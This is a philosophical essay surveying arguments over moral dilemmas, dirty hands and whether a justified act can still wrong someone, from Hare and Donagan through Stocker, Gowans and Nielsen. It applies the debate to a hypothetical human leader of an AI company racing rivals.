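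The second team has the better evidence, mainly because it asked participants to explain their answers. But both teams asked whether Jessica had a duty to rescue *both* swimmers. Williams could say that she had a duty to rescue each but no duty to rescue both, so he could agree with the 79%. To test his view, an experimenter would have to ask about each swimmer separately, and then whether the one she left had any claim on her.

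### Guilt, advice and doubt

The main evidence for dilemmas was the guilt that people feel whichever way they choose. McConnell, and Earl Conee in a 1982 article, objected that this guilt can't prove someone did wrong unless we already assume they did. McConnell thinks the fitting response is regret. If being with Sara was the least evil option, he thinks Mia can't regret choosing it, because it was the most rational thing to do. But she can regret living in a world where such choices arise. That seems to leave out Tom, who might expect her to be sorry about what she did to him as well as about the state of the world.

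McConnell's own argument begins with how people behave in hard cases. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who asked for advice because he was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. If the student had been in a genuine dilemma, an adviser who understood it could only have told him that he ought to do both, which he already believed. He would also have had nothing to doubt afterwards, since he would have known that he had failed to do something he ought to have done. Most of us think it sensible to ask for advice and to have doubts in such a case, so we seem to assume that there is one right answer.

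One reply is that the student did not know whether his dilemma was genuine. McConnell answers that nobody has a criterion for telling genuine dilemmas from apparent ones. If people should treat every conflict as apparent, they never have grounds for thinking that one is genuine. If they should sometimes stop asking and doubting, believers in dilemmas must say that it is irrational to continue, though most people find it reasonable.

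The first half of this answer draws its conclusion too quickly. A person can have good reason to keep searching the house for her keys and still conclude that they are not there. Similarly, someone who looks hard for a solution to a moral conflict and fails to find one has some evidence that none exists. The argument also has little bearing on cases where one duty clearly outweighs the other. Mia can get a good answer from a friend about which promise to keep, and then ask what she should do for Tom.

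### Consequentialists on rules and guilt

A consequentialist has a simpler reason to deny that final requirements conflict. If the right act is the one with the best outcome, the agent should do that act, and if several acts tie for best, she may do any of them.

Brandt used this kind of reasoning in 1972 to answer Nagel's claim that war can leave a person with no innocent choice. He argued that rational and impartial people who thought their own country might have to fight would choose the rules of war likely to do the most good in the long run. Such rules could forbid a great deal, but nobody choosing them for that purpose would want them to forbid every option at once.

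Hare took part in the same debate and was more interested in why Nagel's view seemed right to so many people. He developed his explanation in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which describes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in childhood, such as "keep your promises". They need these principles because they are often short of time and information and tend to make exceptions in their own favour. At the critical level, they choose the principles and settle hard cases by giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, whereas human beings need both levels. On this theory, duties can conflict only at the intuitive level, where simple principles sometimes require incompatible actions.

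In one of Hare's examples, a father in Oxford has promised his children a picnic by the river, but an old friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The father may decide, on reflection, that he ought to show his friend round, but Hare expects him to feel bad about the children. He was brought up well, so breaking a promise troubles him, and he can't switch that reaction off whenever he finds a good exception. His guilt is a by-product of useful training, so it is not evidence that he did wrong.

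Later psychology gives this explanation some support. The encyclopedia entry cites work by Joshua Greene and Jonathan Haidt, who describe moral emotions as fast and automatic and reasoning as slower. If they are right, people will tend to feel guilty whenever they break what is normally a moral rule, even when they had a good reason.

But the father would also feel guilty if he cancelled the picnic out of laziness, and the same training would explain his guilt, which in that case would be accurate. The origin of a feeling therefore doesn't show that it is mistaken, and Hare has to settle separately whether the father wronged his children. He can say that critical thinking justifies the act, but his opponents agree that it was right and still believe that it wronged the children. So Hare weakens the argument from guilt to wrongdoing but gives no independent argument that the father didn't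 wrong his children.

His theory is also less convenient for an AI leader than it may seem. Hare thought people should distrust themselves when they conclude that a good general rule does not apply to them, because they often reason in their own interest. A leader who concludes that her own company is exempt from the rule against endangering strangers is in that position. "Make it up to people when you break a promise" is also a useful principle to teach children. A follower of Hare could tell the leader to restore the hospital records she damaged while racing, because of the good it would do, without accepting that she had wronged the patients.

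### Donagan on conflicts people create for themselves

Alan Donagan, who was not a consequentialist, held that moral rules have no exceptions. This seems to lead to dilemmas, since neither of two conflicting rules can give way. He replied that each rule already contains tacit conditions. Mia's promise to Tom, for example, might include the tacit condition that she would not have to drive him if a friend needed her in hospital. If so, the promise does not require her to drive him on Saturday, and there is no conflict.

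Following Thomas Aquinas, Donagan accepted that a person can face incompatible requirements, but only as a result of their own earlier wrong. Aquinas thought it impossible to be trapped in this way through no fault of one's own. If Mia had known all along that the operation was at noon on Saturday and had made both promises anyway, she would wrong someone whatever she did. McConnell sets such cases aside too, quoting Nagel's remark that they are not disturbing because the person "had to do something wrong in the first place".

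Other opponents of dilemmas reject even this exception. They think morality should always tell people what to do in their current situation, however they got there. The proof supports them, because it doesn't depend on how the conflict arose. If agglomeration and "ought implies can" hold without restriction, they produce the same contradiction whether Mia was unlucky or dishonest. Anyone who accepts Donagan's exception has to limit one of these principles and explain why the limit applies only to people who are at fault.

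Many people seem to treat an inability differently when someone creates it on purpose. Kurthy and colleagues describe an experiment by Chituc and others in which Adams promises to meet a friend for lunch at noon. The drive takes thirty minutes, but Adams decides he would rather not go and stays at home until 11:45. In the experiment, 60% of participants agreed to some degree that at 11:45 it was still true that he ought to meet his friend at noon. Kurthy and colleagues warn that participants may have misread the story because it is odd. Still, the result fits the natural thought that Adams cannot cancel a duty by making it impossible to fulfil.

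Donagan's exception could apply to an AI leader who helped to start the race. Suppose she lured researchers away from a more cautious project by lying to them, and her rivals sped up in response. Racing might now be the least-bad option, but only because of what she did earlier. On Donagan's view, anything she does now may be wrong. Even someone who rejects that view can hold her responsible for the lie, because the lie was not justified and so the consistency objection does not apply to it. The exception does not cover a leader who did nothing wrong in joining a race that others had started.

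### One final requirement and a wrong to someone

In 1983 Philippa Foot separated two uses of "ought". One states an obligation, as in "Mia ought to drive Tom because she promised". The other states which act is morally best, all things considered. Foot thought that obligations can conflict, since a person may have two and be able to meet only one, but that verdicts about the best act cannot.

The two proofs concern verdicts. McConnell explains in a note that he reads O as "ought, all things considered". Suppose Sara's operation matters more than Tom's flight, so that Mia ought, all things considered, to be with Sara. Then line 1 is false, so the first proof can't begin. The second fails for the same reason.

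Does it follow that Mia doesn't wrong Tom? Write F for the final "ought" and W for "Mia wrongs Tom by not driving him". A believer in moral remainders accepts three claims:

- FB: all things considered, Mia ought to be with Sara.
- ¬FA: it is not the case that, all things considered, she ought to drive Tom.
- W: she wrongs Tom by not driving him.

To derive a contradiction from these, a critic also needs the premise that if Mia wrongs Tom by not driving him, then all things considered she ought to drive him (W → FA). This is step 1 of the consistency objection applied to Tom. It does not follow from "ought implies can", agglomeration, deontic consistency or inheritance. Critics such as Nielsen defend it separately, by appealing to what an all-things-considered verdict is.

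A critic could instead read O as a pro tanto duty, which makes lines 1 and 2 both true. But then the other principles become much less plausible. Mia owes Tom a lift and Sara her company, but she has promised nobody that she will do both, so it is hard to see who she could owe the combination to. Deontic consistency fails as well, because one duty can count in favour of an act while another counts against it, as Ross's comparison with physical forces suggests. De Wijze treats the first proof as one of the two main threats to dirty hands, but he also describes genuine dilemmas as conflicts between pro tanto reasons, and on that description the proof is less of a threat than he supposes.

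The same gap appears when neither duty is stronger. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist, such as Michael Zimmerman, answer that she ought to save one or the other, which she can do, so there is no contradiction. We can accept this answer about what Sophie must do without knowing whether the other child had a claim on her that she left unmet.

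How much this gap matters depends on what "wrong" means. In *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, Sayre-McCord (2013) calls acts wrong when they are appropriate grounds for recrimination, condemnation, blame or guilt, and notes that the less the word includes, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. In his sense, it is hard to believe that Mia wronged Tom, since nobody should condemn her for going to the hospital. If "wrong" means only that she broke a promise, everyone can agree that she did wrong, but nothing follows about what she owes him. Opponents of the consistency objection need a meaning between these two, on which Tom can fairly complain and ask for something, such as the price of a new ticket, although Mia is not to blame. The hospital patients have a complaint against a leader who was right to race only if the leader's act was wrong in this sense too.

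## 1990 to 1994: Stocker and Gowans defend unavoidable wrongdoing

Opponents of the consistency objection still had to explain how Mia could wrong Tom by doing what she ought to do. In the early 1990s, Michael Stocker and Christopher Gowans each offered an explanation in a book. Stocker argued that a bad feature of an act stays bad even after the agent rightly decides to go ahead. Gowans argued that the best act can still breach a responsibility to a particular person.

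### Stocker on costs that count twice

Many arguments against moral dilemmas rely on the assumption that a moral judgement about an act is guidance on whether to do it. Stocker (1990) rejected this assumption in *Plural and conflicting values*. In an abstract on PhilPeople, he writes that conflict has seemed to threaten ethics because a theory must apparently either give no guidance or require two acts that nobody can do together.

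Stocker replies that many judgements about acts do not guide action. A historian who calls a dead general's order cruel is not advising him. If "Mia wronged Tom" is a judgement of this kind, a theory can include it without requiring her to be in two places at once. Stocker also points out that every choice rules something out, so incompatible options alone do not make a conflict. Someone who goes to one film misses another, but usually has no reason to agonise over the choice.

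In the book's opening chapter, *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life*, Stocker argues that dirty hands are less strange than they sound, because something similar happens in ordinary decisions. Suppose a woman rightly decides that repairing a tooth is worth £400, and pays for it. The price counts once in her decision, where the benefit outweighs it, and again afterwards, because she is £400 poorer. She can regret losing the money while still being glad she had the tooth repaired.

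Stocker thought that the morally bad features of an act can count twice too. He called the bad feature of a dirty-handed act a "double-counted impossible ought". The ought is impossible because the agent cannot comply with it and also do what she must do overall. It is double-counted because it weighs against the act while she is deciding and remains a bad feature of the act after she has done it.

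For example, suppose a gunman takes ten people hostage in a clinic. He will release them if Nora, a nurse, gives him the medical file of one of her patients, a woman he wants to humiliate. Assume that Nora ought to hand it over. She also ought to keep her patient's confidence, and she can't do both. While she is deciding, the betrayal counts against handing over the file, but ten lives count for more. After the hostages are free, she has still betrayed her patient. Nora feels bad about the betrayal, and her patient will be angry about it if she finds out.

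Counting the betrayal twice sounds like an accounting error. To use invented numbers, if freeing the hostages counts 50 points in favor of handing over the file and betraying the patient counts 30 against, handing it over comes out 20 points ahead. If Nora subtracts the 30 points again, it comes out 10 points behind, and she should have refused. A critic will say that she should count the betrayal only once, when she decides.

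Stocker answers that the second count does not subtract anything further, so the act stays 20 points ahead. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, disagrees with Stocker's conclusion but explains his reasoning. We count a bad feature of an act once when we recognise it as bad, and again when we judge that the act was justified despite it. We could not say "despite" if the bad feature had disappeared.

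This answers the bookkeeping charge, but double counting explains only how something regrettable can remain after a right decision, not why some of what remains is a wrong. The woman with the tooth is £400 poorer, and nobody has wronged her. Nora may also have missed her lunch, and that loss remains after her decision just as the betrayal does, but only the betrayal is a wrong. Stocker does distinguish the two kinds of case in *Dirty Hands and Ordinary Life*, where he says that ordinary conflicts can be justified and still regrettable, whereas in cases of dirty hands what morality requires is also immoral.

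### Acts that other people's wrongs make necessary

Stocker also thought that serious cases arise because someone else has behaved immorally. Nora has no reason to betray her patient until the gunman gives her one, and when she hands over the file she carries out part of his plan. De Wijze likewise observes that evil people's projects can compel others to use morally dubious means against them.

A nurse might open a patient's confidential file during a flood to find the phone number of his brother, who owns a boat. She would also be breaching a confidence for a good reason, but she would not be helping anyone do harm, and few people would say she has dirty hands.

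The condition partly explains why Nora might feel tainted, but it is less useful for deciding who has a complaint. In Coady's quarantine case, nobody behaved wickedly, but a detained man who turns out to be healthy still seems to have a claim to his lost wages.

Stocker's condition would make much depend on the motives of the AI leader's rivals. If they are reckless, she resembles Nora, because their misconduct made her act necessary. But each company might sincerely and reasonably believe that the others are more dangerous. In that case nobody may have behaved immorally, and the condition would not apply. The hospital patients whose records she damaged would have lost them whatever her rivals' motives.

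### Gowans on what deliberation can conclude

Gowans (1994), in *Innocence Lost*, agreed with McConnell that genuine dilemmas do not exist, so it is easy to mistake him for a critic of unavoidable wrongdoing. He defended what he called the options thesis. When A and B conflict, correct moral deliberation ends in exactly one of these conclusions:

- The agent ought to do A (OA).
- The agent ought to do B (OB).
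- She ought to do one or the other, but neither in particular (¬OA & ¬OB & O(A ∨ B), where ∨ means "or").

Gowans's argument for this, as Lane presents it, starts from the claim that moral deliberation is practical. A person who sincerely believes that she morally ought to do something intends to do it, though weakness of will may stop her from doing it. Gowans adds that it is irrational to intend to do something you know you can't do, and also irrational to intend to do each of two things without intending to do both.

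Suppose Mia concluded that she ought to drive Tom and that she ought to be with Sara. She would intend to do each, so she would have to intend to do both, which she knows she can't do. So she cannot rationally reach both conclusions.

The principle about intending both resembles agglomeration, which Williams rejected for "ought", but it is more plausible for intentions. A man who intends to marry Susan in June and intends to marry Joan in July intends to marry both, even if he hasn't noticed.

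A Swedish reviewer of the book objected that Gowans treats a final obligation as the result of deliberation, when it might instead be a moral fact that deliberation can miss. Perhaps, the reviewer suggested, morality only describes the moral features of the world and is not meant to guide anybody.

The reviewer also noticed that Gowans limits the link between judgement and intention to people who take morality seriously and look to it for guidance. Gowans thought this was harmless because other people would not feel guilty after a moral conflict. But someone who does not automatically intend to do what they ought to do can still wonder whether they are guilty of something. The reviewer also doubted that we know what rationality requires in every kind of situation.

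These are good reasons to think Gowans needed to argue more for the options thesis, but they do not help defenders of the consistency objection. If the options thesis is false, some conflicts may end in two incompatible requirements, and people would face more unavoidable wrongdoing than Gowans believed.

### Sophie and the child she does not save

In *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie keeps her son Jan, and the guard takes her daughter Eva. Gowans denies that she had one final duty to save Jan and another to save Eva. She ought to have saved one or the other, and she did. But he thinks she also had a responsibility to Eva, which she did not fulfil. He thinks she is right to feel guilty about that. If she had saved Eva, she would have wronged Jan instead.

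Gowans calls the general claim the remainders thesis. On this thesis, the options thesis is true, but in some conflicts the agent does something wrong whatever she does, "in the sense of transgressing some moral value". He uses "wrong" in two senses. An act can be wrong because it goes against the correct conclusion of deliberation, or because it breaches a responsibility to someone. Sophie's act was wrong only in the second sense, because it breached a responsibility to Eva. So Gowans can accept that a justified act is never the wrong choice and still hold that it sometimes wrongs someone.

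Lane objects that views like this make wrongdoing a matter of luck. On such views, the guard's cruelty makes Sophie a wrongdoer even though she does as well as anyone could in her position. This conflicts with the control principle, according to which how morally a person acts cannot depend on things outside her control.

The force of this point depends on whether everyone who does wrong deserves blame. Lane tentatively assumes that they do, in proportion to the wrong. On that assumption, it would be monstrous to say that Sophie did wrong. Gowans thinks that a person can do wrong without being blameworthy, so the guard's cruelty can determine whether Eva has a complaint without making Sophie any worse as a person. Luck affects other obligations in the same way. If a fire destroys a man's shop and leaves him unable to repay a friend, the friend can say that he hasn't been repaid without blaming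 the man for the fire.

### From distress to wrongdoing

Williams and Walzer described people who feel guilty after acting rightly. Gowans thought that they had relied too much on description and had not explained why the guilt made sense. He offered an inference to the best explanation, which Lane sets out in roughly these steps:

1. People sometimes feel moral distress even though they have done what was right all things considered.
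2. It seems to us that their distress is appropriate.
3. The explanation that fits best with our other moral beliefs is that they have done wrong.
4. We should accept whichever explanation of an intuition fits best with our other intuitions.

Therefore, people can do wrong unavoidably.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because the guilt has other possible explanations. Hare traced it to useful training, and McConnell took it to be regret about the world. Earl Conee suggested that it fits the agent's own mistaken principles. Someone who believes that people must repay every debt will feel guilty about defaulting, even if defaulting was best.

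Lane agrees with McConnell and Conee that nobody does wrong unavoidably, but he rejects their explanations of the distress. Regret about the world does not explain a feeling that a person directs at herself, and Conee's suggestion does not explain why other people share the agent's judgement. If an executioner killed an innocent man for overriding moral reasons and then shrugged it off, onlookers would think something was badly wrong with him.

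Williams offers a better alternative in his later account of agent-regret, the regret people feel about their own actions. It can extend to harm they caused through no fault of their own. The careful driver who kills a boy on a sled may feel it. Lane thinks Sophie's distress could be the same emotion. It would then be about what she did, and other people would find it fitting, but it would not show that she had done wrong.

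Gowans can point out that the driver owed the boy careful driving and drove carefully, while Sophie owed Eva protection and did not give it. If we think that Sophie has something to apologise to Eva for, and that the driver can only say how sorry he is, agent-regret does not explain the difference. But a critic may not share that reaction, and can say that Sophie's duty to protect Eva ended when she could no longer protect both children.

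Gowans and Lane also disagree about how much weight to give such reactions. Gowans adapted John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together, and he gave neither priority. He thought the supposed rule against calling a right act wrong was "neither self-evidently true nor supported by common usage".

Lane gives the rule some initial credibility because it is abstract. Self-interest, emotion, culture and evolution can distort people's judgements about particular cases. They are less likely to distort judgements about a rule that does not praise or condemn anything in particular, and Lane sees no way this one benefits him. But it would benefit an AI leader who had decided to race, because combined with step 2 of the consistency objection, it would free her from owing anyone anything. She therefore has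 less reason than Lane to trust her feeling that the rule is obvious, though that does not make it false.

Experiments could test what common usage supports, but those Lane discusses address a different question. Chituc and colleagues, who tested the story of Adams and his lunch appointment, asked about people who could not do what they had agreed to do. Participants' ratings of whether these people ought to do it correlated with their ratings of blame, not with their ratings of ability.

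Lane argues this may count against unavoidable wrongdoing, because Sophie is not to blame for being in the guard's power. But the people in these stories could not do what they had agreed to, whereas Sophie could have saved Eva and was right to save one of the children. The results don't show whether people would say that someone who did the right thing had also wronged a person.

How an experimenter asks the question may also matter. Lane cites research on free will by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, who found that people answered abstract questions differently from questions about emotional stories. People might likewise agree that a right act can never be wrong and then say that Sophie wronged Eva. Lane would attribute their answer about Sophie to emotion, but Gowans thinks emotion can sometimes help us notice a moral truth we would otherwise miss.

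### What a responsibility to a person is

Gowans still had to explain why failing to meet an outweighed responsibility is wrong. He starts from the idea that every person has a unique value. If a television breaks, a new one can replace it completely. In Sophocles's play *Antigone*, King Creon condemns Antigone to death and suggests that his son Haemon, her fiancé, can find another woman. We rightly find this absurd, because no other woman could replace her.

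People have responsibilities to one another because of this value and their relationships. A woman who saves her husband from drowning before a stranger need not think that he is worth more, since she has a responsibility to him that she does not have to the stranger. Gowans thinks that we learn what responsibilities are from family, friends and lovers, and then work out by analogy what we owe to people we do not know. For instance, a malnourished child deserves food from someone, although it may be hard to say from whom.

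On this theory, our responsibilities come from separate people, not from a single rule that guarantees they will never clash, so what one person needs from us may conflict with what another needs. When that happens, we can decide which responsibility should guide our action, but the person we disappoint remains just as valuable.

This is the basis of Gowans's answer to Hare. Gowans would say that Hare's Oxford father feels bad about the cancelled picnic because he has let his children down, and not just because of how he was brought up. Gowans argues that utilitarian and Kantian theories eliminate real moral conflict only by no longer treating persons as the direct objects of moral concern. In a review of *Innocence Lost*, Oberdiek (1994) writes that utilitarians and Kantians, unlike Gowans, deny that our ultimate responsibilities are to specific persons.

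The charge against utilitarians is that their basic duty is to produce as much well-being as possible, so they have duties to the father's children only because the children's well-being is part of the total. Kantians tell us to respect people as ends in themselves. Gowans argues that this means respecting a person's capacity to act rationally and morally, which every rational being shares, rather than the particular person with her own history and attachments.

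Hare could reply that he has not forgotten the children, since he gives their interests the same weight as everyone else's. The Swedish reviewer made a similar point on behalf of Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, whose theory we could read as a proposal for weighing different people's legitimate claims against one another. Persons would then be central to utilitarianism again, and Gowans would have to object to how it treats a claim after it has been outweighed. A utilitarian can recommend being kind to the person whose claim was outweighed if kindness does some good, but cannot say that the person is still owed anything because of the claim itself.

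The reviewer liked the idea that obligations come from the legitimate demands of individuals, but thought Gowans had only sketched a theory. Gowans does not say how to weigh one person's demands against another's, or answer Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* that moral principles based on how acts affect particular people are inadequate.

Parfit argues that a major policy affects who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. People born later usually can't complain that the policy made them worse off, since they would not have existed without it. Gowans says that we have responsibilities to future generations, but he does not work out what they are. An AI race could also change who is born, so it is not clear that Gowans's theory would give people born decades later a complaint against a leader who took part. The problem does not arise for the hospital patients, who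 already exist.

Lane also objects that Gowans's theory may not account for distress over harming animals. Suppose a hiker stranded in the wilderness with two dogs will starve unless he eats one of them. He may be right to kill the dog and still feel terrible afterwards, but he has not breached a responsibility to a person. Gowans accepts that we have responsibilities to animals but leaves them for another occasion. Lane argues that if the theory explains the distress only when the victim is a person, it may not be the best explanation of the distress in general.

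Lane also thinks it odd to say that someone can have an obligation to do something but ought not to do it. Following Peter Singer, he takes "I have an obligation" to mean the same as "I ought to". But the combination is less odd if, as Foot thought, an obligation differs from a verdict about which act is best. To reject Foot's distinction, Lane needs to show that Tom's claim ends when a better use of Mia's time appears, and the meaning of "obligation" does not settle whether it does.

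### Whether regret needs different kinds of value

Gowans says responsibilities are comparable but not convertible. An investor who chooses a return of $100,000 over one of $50,000 gets everything the smaller return would have given her, and more. Someone who chooses a painting by Kandinsky over one by Degas may have chosen the better picture, but it does not include the Degas. Similarly, Sophie can't count saving Jan as partly saving Eva. Stocker also warns against confusing the claim that two values can be compared with the claim that they can be measured on a common scale.

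The example of the paintings suggests that regret makes sense only if there is more than one kind of value. If beauty came in a single kind, the buyer would have more of it and nothing to regret. Since it seems rational for her to miss the Degas, there must be several kinds. Thomas Hurka's 1996 article "Monism, Pluralism, and Rational Regret" examines whether rational regret does need plural values.

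Rational regret does not seem to require more than one kind of value when the goods belong to different people. Lane takes an example from Ole Martin Moen in which someone must give either 10 units of pleasure to A or 8 units to B. Pleasure is the only value involved, and it is better to help A. But A's 10 units do not include B's 8, and it is not irrational to be sorry that B went without.

This helps Gowans against one of Lane's objections. Gowans claims that his view does not depend on plural values, because a single principle, such as helping friends, can give someone responsibilities to two friends whom she cannot help at the same time. Lane replies that if both responsibilities come from a single value, they should be convertible. But B's loss in Moen's example does not become part of A's gain just because both involve pleasure. Gowans needs only the friends to be separate people.

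The same example makes regret a weaker sign of wrongdoing. A utilitarian who believes that pleasure is the only good can regret the loss of B's 8 units without thinking that anyone has wronged B, who may have had no claim to them. Stocker's double counting explains this kind of regret. To conclude that someone was wronged, an opponent of the consistency objection must add that the person who lost out was entitled to what he lost.

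Lane doubts that the buyer's regret has much to do with convertibility in any case. If the buyer chose the Kandinsky over a pleasant picture by an unknown local artist, she would hardly miss the local picture, even though it also has qualities that the Kandinsky lacks. Lane concludes that people feel more regret about the Degas because they are unsure whether they made the right choice. But Gowans could also expect her to care less about the local picture, because it is a smaller loss even if nothing replaces it.

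### The hiker who took the car

Unlike Sophie, an AI leader for whom racing is the least-bad option has one choice that is better than the other. Gowans also gives an example where one choice is better. Craig and Roberto, an inexperienced hiker, become separated on a hike. Craig breaks his arm looking for his friend and reaches a picnic area, where two young women eventually arrive in a car. His appearance frightens them, and they hurry to leave. He fears that they will not send help and that nobody else will come for days, so he grabs the keys to take their car and get help himself.

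Suppose Craig was right to take the women's car. Lane imagines him saying afterwards that he need not worry about them because his duty to them was outweighed. The women would be outraged, and most of us would agree with them. Gowans's theory explains this reaction by holding that Craig had a responsibility not to take their car, and that Roberto's need for help did not cancel it.

Lane offers another explanation. Craig did nothing wrong when he took the car, but he harmed the women by taking it and acquired new obligations to them. We disapprove of his remark because he is ignoring those obligations. Lane therefore accepts step 1 of the consistency objection, that a justified act is not wrong, but rejects step 2, that someone who has done no wrong owes nothing.

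Both explanations fit the outrage, so the example does not decide between them, but a variation might. Suppose the women were asleep in a tent when Craig took the car, and he returned it with a full tank before they woke up. They suffered no fright or inconvenience, so on Lane's account it is hard to see what he would have to make up for. Gowans can say that Craig still used their car without permission and owes them at least an explanation. Members of the public are in a similar position if an AI leader exposes them to the risk of a catastrophe that does not happen.

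## 1996 to 2022: Nielsen's objection to dirty hands and the replies

Stocker and Gowans tried to explain how someone can do wrong by making the right choice. Kai Nielsen, a philosopher at the University of Calgary, rejected the idea that anyone can in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands*, which first appeared in 1996 and again in 2000 and 2007. He accepted that politicians must sometimes take horrible measures to prevent something worse, but denied that doing so makes them guilty of a moral crime.

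### Nielsen on the lesser evil

Nielsen discussed Walzer's politician, who orders the torture of a prisoner to find hidden bombs. As Primoratz (2007) summarises Nielsen's view in *Politics and Morality*, the politician has a terrible choice between grave evils, but she is not in a dilemma. She can often find out which evil is smaller, and then she ought to choose it. Nielsen thought that people who deny that morality can demand such measures are evading a moral question.

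Nielsen called his position weak consequentialism, though it is less controversial than the name suggests. He claimed only that nobody can specify in advance a kind of act whose consequences will never matter to whether it is right. Consequentialists usually make the stronger claim that outcomes alone decide whether an act is right. Nielsen's claim rules out absolute prohibitions and little else. A weak consequentialist can be a utilitarian, but she can also agree with Ross that promises count in their own right, as long as a promise can give way when enough is at stake.

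So weak consequentialism does not support step 1 of the consistency objection, the claim that a justified act is not wrong. Ross rejected absolute rules but still thought that a person who rightly breaks a promise owes something for it. Walzer thought that a politician can be right to override the rule against torture but is still guilty for doing so. Nielsen needs a further argument to get from "she chose the lesser evil" to "she did no wrong".

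His argument depends on what "ought" means. In a passage that de Wijze quotes from the 1996 version, Nielsen first says that we do no wrong "everything considered" when we choose the lesser evil. He then says that the lesser evil is what we "through and through ought" to do, and that in doing it we "cannot (pace Walzer et al.) do wrong". He adds that acts which would normally be horribly wrong are not "everything considered wrong" in these circumstances. Walzer could accept both "everything considered" claims, since he hopes the politician will give the order. He disagrees only with the unqualified claim that we cannot do wrong in choosing the lesser evil.

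Nielsen expected the politician to feel guilty, because she has broken a rule that normally binds her very tightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned against confusing feeling guilty with being guilty. That warning shows only that her feeling could be mistaken. If she wronged the prisoner, the feeling is accurate, so Nielsen has to show that she did not wrong the prisoner before he can dismiss her guilt.

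Nielsen also thought that talk of dirty hands was harmful, because it is hard enough to work out which evil is smaller and find the nerve to choose it without adding a confused dilemma. This is a reasonable worry about a politician with 24 hours to find the bombs. But an AI leader deciding whether to race usually has more time and less certain evidence, and Nielsen admitted that it is often difficult to establish that a terrible measure will prevent something worse. The thought of wronging people may help her if it makes her check her forecasts again.

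According to Primoratz, Nielsen concludes that a case of dirty hands presents no moral dilemma and that a person who acts rightly in one has no reason to feel guilty. Neither conclusion concerns what the politician should do for the prisoner afterwards. Inferring from Nielsen's view that she owes him nothing requires step 2 of the consistency objection, that someone who has done no wrong owes nothing for what she did.

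Nielsen can reject that step without giving up his theory. A weak consequentialist can recognise a duty to make good the losses one causes, or recommend repair because it would do some good. He could tell the AI leader that she has no reason to feel guilty about the hospital records she damaged while racing, but that she must still pay to restore them. On this view, the patients could not complain that she had wronged them by running the hurried test, but they could complain if she refused to pay.

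### The all-things-considered argument

De Wijze sets out the reasoning behind Nielsen's claim in nine steps. He worked on them with Eve Garrard, whom he thanks as a sceptical opponent of his own views, so they are unlikely to be a caricature. In a slightly shorter form, the argument is:

1. An agent has reasons for and against an act. By weighing them all, she reaches a verdict.
2. One reason can outweigh another, but nothing can outweigh the verdict, because it already takes every reason into account.
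3. An act is right if the verdict favours it, and wrong if the verdict goes against it.
4. Moral principles are not absolute, so when they conflict, one can give way and the agent can still reach a verdict.
5. Believers in dirty hands say that some acts are both right and wrong.
6. They are therefore saying that the verdict on such an act both favours it and goes against it.
7. There can be only one verdict on an act in a given situation.
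8. So no act is both right and wrong, and dirty hands are impossible.

A believer in dirty hands can accept most of this. Walzer does not think that the politician should both give the order and refuse to give it. The trouble is that line 3 changes the meaning of "wrong". Until then, it could mean that an act breaches a duty to someone, but line 3 makes it mean "wrong on balance", which is the closure view. De Wijze adds a note on Gardner's definition of that view at the same point in his version. Line 6 depends on the change, because otherwise the claim that the politician wronged the prisoner does not imply that she should have refused.

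Suppose line 3 said only that an agent should do an act if the verdict favours it and should not if the verdict goes against it. Walzer could agree and still say that the verdict favoured torture and that the politician wronged the prisoner by ordering it. He would not contradict himself, because he would be giving only one verdict.

The closure view therefore already contains the conclusion that the argument is supposed to prove. If no act is wrong unless it is wrong all things considered, then an act that is justified all things considered is not wrong. De Wijze makes a similar complaint about the proofs that duties cannot conflict. He quotes T. B. Weber, who argued in 2002 that "ought implies can" is plausible only to people who already believe that nobody ever has to do wrong. The complaint has more force against the closure view, because that view is so close to the conclusion.

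A circular argument can still have a true conclusion, and there may be independent reasons to accept the closure view. De Wijze thinks philosophers find the view attractive because they want a moral theory that guides action in every situation. But a theory can do that without the closure view. For example, "Give the order, and afterwards answer to the prisoner for it" is clear advice.

The critics can find a better reason in the work of Garrett Cullity, another contributor to Primoratz's volume. He argues that if a person's own fulfilment could sometimes justify breaking a moral rule, we would have to distinguish morality from "morality-when-it's-justified", and only the latter would be important. A critic of dirty hands can similarly argue that once we separate wrongs from unjustified wrongs, perhaps only the unjustified ones need concern anybody.

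This is a serious challenge because it doesn't assume the closure view. It is persuasive about the time before a decision, when an agent who wants to know what to do needs only to avoid unjustified wrongs, but less persuasive about the time afterwards, when the victim may want to know what happens next. But believers in dirty hands still have to say what difference a justified wrong makes at that point.

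The closure view is also less useful to an AI leader than it looks. Absolutists, who think that some acts are never permissible, can accept it too. An absolutist about torture reasons that it is never justified because it is always wrong, while Nielsen reasons that it was not wrong in this case because it was justified. Both assume that an act cannot be both justified and wrong, but that assumption does not settle which of the two an act is. Someone who is certain that it is wrong to endanger strangers could use the closure view to conclude that racing is never justified.

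### Gardner on defeated reasons

Gardner rejected the closure view in *Offences and Defences* (2007), a collection of essays on the philosophy of criminal law. He argued that a justification defeats the reasons against an act without cancelling them.

The car crash defeats the doctor's reason to meet her friend at the restaurant but doesn't cancel it, so she still needs a justification for not being there. Her friend would have cancelled that reason by phoning to call off the dinner.

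The point supports Williams's claim that an outweighed duty does not disappear. It also explains why people ask for justifications. They do so when something still counts against what a person did.

But a defeated reason can remain a reason without anyone being wronged, as when Nora the nurse missed her lunch. So Gardner's point has to be about duties in particular. Even then, a defender of the closure view can say that a defeated duty no longer binds the doctor, although it explains why she should phone her friend when she has finished. Gardner has shown that something is left of the duty, but the critic can still refuse to call what is left a wrong.

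### De Wijze on roles and on what nothing can replace

De Wijze published a short response to Nielsen in the same journal in 1996, and his 2022 article is a much longer defence of dirty hands. He admits that he has no conclusive argument. Like Stocker, he holds that the bad feature of an act counts again after the decision. He adds that when the verdict overrides a reason, that reason no longer guides action, but acting against it is still wrong.

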